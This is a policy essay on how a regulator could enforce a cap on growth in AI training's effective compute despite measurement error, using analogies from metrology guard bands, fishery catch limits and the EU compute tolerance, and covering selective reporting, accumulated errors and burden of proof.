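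A regulator could use the estimated trend in algorithmic progress to set a provisional limit on the training run, then use the model's measured growth over the previous generation to decide whether the developer may deploy it. The regulator could set a looser provisional limit for a developer whose trial runs show little algorithmic gain, although small trials can miss gains that grow with scale.

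### Guard bands

Inspectors in other fields have long had to enforce limits with imperfect instruments. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, distinguishes between a tolerance limit on the true value (such as 10 nanograms of mercury per litre of waste water) and an acceptance limit on the measured value. The gap between the two is called a guard band. A guard band of two standard errors is common, and it keeps the chance of wrongly accepting an item at or below 2.3% if the errors are normally distributed.

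For a cap on effective compute, the guard band would be two standard errors of the logarithm. With a standard error of σ = 0.16, the margin is a factor of about 1.4 and the permitted step is a factor of 2.9.

The guide also describes simple acceptance, in which inspectors accept any measured value up to the tolerance limit. The chance of a wrong decision can then reach 50% for a value close to the limit. To keep such errors tolerable, inspectors can limit the measurement uncertainty. One rule for measuring instruments requires the expanded uncertainty (two standard errors) to be no more than a third of the largest permitted error. An AI regulator could similarly reject a measured step if the method used to measure it is too imprecise.

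OIML notes that wrong decisions are rare when a production process seldom makes items near the limit. A cap would push models toward the limit, because developers that want the largest permitted model would aim close to it. The 5% in the formula is the chance of a breach at the limit itself, so it would apply to many models instead of a few.

The comparison is also imperfect because the guide applies to quantities with essentially one true value, after inspectors have corrected for known systematic errors. A step's value depends on the reference method and the task, and nobody knows how to correct it fully for post-training. Inspectors can also check an instrument against a calibrated standard. The nearest equivalent for effective compute is a model trained with the reference method, whose effective compute equals its physical compute by definition. A regulator could give a measuring team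 such a model without revealing its training compute, then compare the team's estimate with the true figure. This would test the curve's accuracy only up to the compute of the largest reference run.

### Catch limits for fish

American fishery managers use a formula with the same form as the one above. Scientists estimate an overfishing limit, the largest catch consistent with the best long-term yield. Managers then choose P*, the acceptable probability that the permitted catch exceeds the true, unknown limit. Shertzer, Prager and Williams (2008) demonstrated a way to keep the probability of overfishing at a preset low level. Federal regulations specify the acceptable probability for some fisheries (Gulf Council, *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems*, 2019).

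*A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011) compared repeated assessments of 17 fish stocks off the American west coast and found a typical σ of 0.36. If managers accept a 40% probability of overfishing (P*), the permitted catch is 91% of the overfishing limit. The same buffer would reduce a cap of 4 to a permitted step of 3.7. The buffer is small only because managers accept such a high probability of overfishing. At 5%, the same σ would reduce the permitted step to 2.2.

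Their method also shows why a regulator should not take σ from a developer's own error bars. Individual assessments reported an average error of 18%, but assessments of the same stock varied by 37%. For Pacific whiting, a species with unusually good data, 15 assessments put the 1985 spawning stock anywhere from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. The shortspine thornyhead had one of the smallest reported errors, 9%, but the largest variation between assessments. Ralston and colleagues explain that scientists with poor data often assume values they cannot estimate, which makes their results look more certain. A developer could do the same by assuming a value for the irreducible loss.

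A regulator could instead ask several teams to measure the same pairs of models, then calculate σ from the spread of their results. This would still understate the uncertainty if the teams made the same mistakes. The fishery scientists called their estimate a lower bound, partly because it left out errors in forecasts and in estimates of the best rate of fishing.

The Pacific council also doubled σ for stocks in the middle tier of data quality and doubled it again for those in the lowest. For AI models, a developer that disclosed all its reference runs might get σ = 0.16, while one with less evidence might get 0.32 or 0.64. At p = 5%, these values permit measured steps of 3.1, 2.4 and 1.4 under a cap of 4. Developers would have a reason to improve their measurements and share the evidence.

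Simulations provide some evidence that such buffers work. In *An evaluation of acceptable biological catch (ABC) harvest control rules* (Wiedenmann, Wilberg and colleagues, 2016), rules with a buffer limited how often overfishing occurred, and modest buffers were generally enough. But *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* cautions that the choice of P* alone does not describe all of a rule's risks.

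Regulating AI differs from managing fisheries in two important ways. After a year of overfishing, managers can often let a stock recover by lowering the next limit, but a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied its parameters. A tolerance of 40% would therefore be hard to defend for AI if the cap marks a serious danger. A developer can also influence the assessment by training its model and choosing its tests with the rule in mind, which a fish stock cannot do.

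### The European Union's 30% tolerance

The closest precedent in AI law concerns physical compute. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) lets developers estimate training compute by any method, provided that in their "best judgement" the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Developers must document their assumptions and the uncertainties. The Commission allows for error partly because developers may need to estimate compute before training ends.

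The 30% tolerance for compute estimates is a standard of accuracy, not a safety margin. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold, and still be within the tolerance. The possible error is larger for the ratio of two models' compute. If the old model's true compute is 30% below its estimate and the new model's is 30% above, the true ratio is about 1.9 times the estimated one (1.3/0.7). A cap on growth in physical compute should therefore require developers to count both models' compute in the same way, so that most errors cancel.

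The guidelines also leave out compute that matters a great deal for algorithmic progress. Developers don't have to count compute used for exploratory research that leads to more efficient training, or for training the larger model in distillation. They must count compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples they discard, but not publicly accessible synthetic data. These rules are a reasonable way to define one model's training compute, but they do not limit a large gain in efficiency.

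A developer whose model is wrongly judged to exceed the EU threshold takes on extra duties, whereas one whose model is wrongly judged to exceed a cap cannot deploy it. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than physical compute but much harder to measure. They think regulators should use compute thresholds to identify models for further scrutiny, and generally should not rely on thresholds alone to decide which safeguards developers must use.

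### When developers choose the measurement

In all these precedents, the allowance for error assumes honest measurement, but a developer under a cap could measure its step several times and report only the lowest result. If its true step is exactly 4 and the highest permitted measurement is 3.1, a single measurement has a 5% chance of passing. With five independent measurements, the chance that at least one passes is 23%, and with ten it is 40%.

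The choice of method gives developers even more freedom. In the earlier example of two losses, a developer could report a step of 2.3 instead of 3.5, without saying anything false, by using the lowest published value for the irreducible loss instead of the one Gundlach and colleagues used. This reduces the measured step by a factor of 1.5, which is more than the margin of 1.3.

To limit manipulation, the regulator should specify the test text, the reference curve and the number of measurements before the developer trains the model, and should use the average of all the measurements, including any that the developer would prefer to discard. This is better than setting a larger margin, which penalises developers that measure honestly and still leaves room to manipulate the result.

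### Errors over repeated steps

A margin that is large enough for one step may be too small for a series of steps, because a shared bias accumulates faster than random errors. With an error factor of 1.3 per step, n independent errors combine to a factor of 1.3^√n, while a bias of 1.3 in the same direction each time compounds to 1.3^n.

| Steps | Independent errors | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
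| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 8.2 |

Four permitted steps, each measured at 3.1, multiply to about 90. If every measurement was too low by a factor of 1.3, the true total would be 256, the same as four steps of 4, so a margin of 1.3 on each step is just enough for a shared bias of that size. If the errors are independent, the true total has only a 5% chance of exceeding about 150, so the same margins are stricter than a limit on total growth requires.

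Random errors need not accumulate if the regulator measures each model once on a fixed curve and keeps the result. Suppose the estimate for the second model in a series is too high. The first step then looks too large, but the next looks too small by the same factor. The measured growth over the whole series depends only on the estimates for the first and last models, though a shared bias would still accumulate. A regulator could therefore enforce a separate limit on growth over a year or more.

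The chance of a breach also grows with the number of models. If five developers each took four steps a year, all at the permitted limit and each with a 5% risk of a breach, at least one step would probably exceed the cap (a 64% chance if the errors are independent). To keep the chance of any breach in the year at 5%, the regulator would have to set p at about 0.26% for each step. With σ = 0.16, the permitted step would fall from 3.1 to 2.6.

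### Improving the measurement

Reducing the error would let a regulator permit larger steps without accepting more risk. A public body could train a series of models with one published method and fit a reference curve that every developer must use. The test text could remain secret so that nobody could train on it.

The reference runs seem to require a manageable amount of compute. The public Delphi experiments suggested that a careful team could extrapolate over a factor of about 300 and still estimate effective compute to within a factor of 2. For a model with an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest reference run would then need about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, could perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its theoretical speed. At 40% of that speed, 1,000 A100s would finish the run in about a month. The smaller runs in the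 series would need additional compute.

The regulator would have to replace the curve whenever models outgrew it. During each change, it could measure the same models on both the old and new curves and apply the cap to the larger of the two steps, so that a developer could not gain from the switch.

Independent re-measurement would address selective reporting. In Europe, the Commission has had the power to request information and evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss harder cases between countries that do not trust each other. An inspector could rerun part of a declared training run in a data centre that both sides trust. Secure hardware could show that the model under test has the same parameters as the one in use, without revealing them. Many of these tools still need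 years of development, and a country could try to hide a training run. Scher and Thiergart also name algorithmic progress as one of the main difficulties.

Repeating measurements reduces only random error. Averaging four independent results would reduce an error factor from 1.3 to 1.14 and raise the permitted step under a cap of 4 from 3.1 to 3.5.

Shorter intervals make it less dangerous to rely on the historical trend, but if a regulator relies on measured steps, they can reduce permitted growth because each step needs its own margin. If a regulator divided a cap of 4 into two steps of 2, each with a margin of 1.3, the total permitted growth would be 1.54 × 1.54, or 2.4, instead of the 3.1 permitted by a single step with the same margin. To avoid this, the regulator could inspect often without dividing the cap, comparing each new model with the same older one until the next generation begins.

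### A second limit

No reference curve for loss measures the main gains from post-training, so a regulator would need another limit to cover them. A limit on physical compute is the easiest to verify. If physical compute can at most double between generations, the true growth in effective compute can exceed a factor of 4 only if the algorithmic multiplier exceeds 2. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8 months, the multiplier would pass 2 after 8 months, but a single large innovation or a first reasoning model could push it past 2 at once.

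Capability tests cover post-training more directly. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators combine training compute with capability evaluations to catch the most capable models. Under a cap, a large jump in dangerous capabilities could lead to a review even if the measured step was small. A review would be better than an automatic ban because tests for faster progress can give many false alarms.

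*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that agencies could treat a change in training compute as one sign of how much a product has changed, and so whether it needs a new review. A change in measured effective compute could serve the same purpose. Exceeding the threshold would only lead to a closer look at the model, so the regulator would not need to know that a step of 4 is safe and a step of 5 is not. Such a rule would be easier to defend than a ban but would restrain developers less.

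### Harmless models and missed gains

Any margin blocks some models that comply with the cap. With an error factor of 1.3, a model with a true step of 3.5 would fail a measured limit of 3.1 about 80% of the time, and one with a true step of 3 would fail 44% of the time. To be 95% sure of passing, a developer would have to aim for a true step of 2.4. The margin therefore reduces the developer's room for growth twice, once because the regulator lowers the limit and again because the developer has to stay below that limit in case the measurement comes out too high.

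Some of these models would have been harmless even above the cap, because the size of a step is weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous. Defenders of a margin can reply that the delay need not be permanent. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary measures based on compute if regulators can remove them once they prove unnecessary. A developer could deploy a blocked model after further tests, or after a more precise measurement put it under the limit. This seems a good answer if the tests are reliable, but otherwise the exemption would reintroduce the uncertainty that the margin was meant to cover.

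A stricter margin also gives developers more reason to seek gains where the regulator does not measure them. They could shift spending from pre-training to post-training, or let the model use more compute for each answer. The regulator can respond by testing the model with its best tools and plenty of compute for each answer, but this is expensive and would miss any gains from better ways of using the model found after the test.

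### Who has to prove what

When a measured step is close to the cap, whether it passes depends on who bears the burden of proof. In an example from OIML, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard error of 2%. If the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. This is the reverse of a safety margin, because it puts the acceptance limit above the legal one.

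A developer could demand that the regulator be 95% sure of a breach before acting. With an error factor of 1.3 and a cap of 4, the regulator could then act only against measured steps above 5.2, or above 6.5 if it had to be 99.9% sure. If the developer instead has to show with 95% confidence that it complied, the limit is 3.1. Whether a measured step between 3.1 and 5.2 is lawful therefore depends on which side has to prove its case at 95% confidence.

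A regulator could require a developer to prove compliance before deploying a model, but have to prove a breach itself before imposing a fine. Supporters of a cap can reasonably argue for the first rule because the developer knows most about its model and chose to build it close to the limit, and developers can reasonably argue for the second because nobody should be penalized for a measurement error. Under these rules, a model with a measured step of 4 would stay undeployed while independent teams measured it again, but its developer would not be fined. The regulator would have to average the new results with the old ones, because otherwise the developer could keep asking for measurements until one passed.
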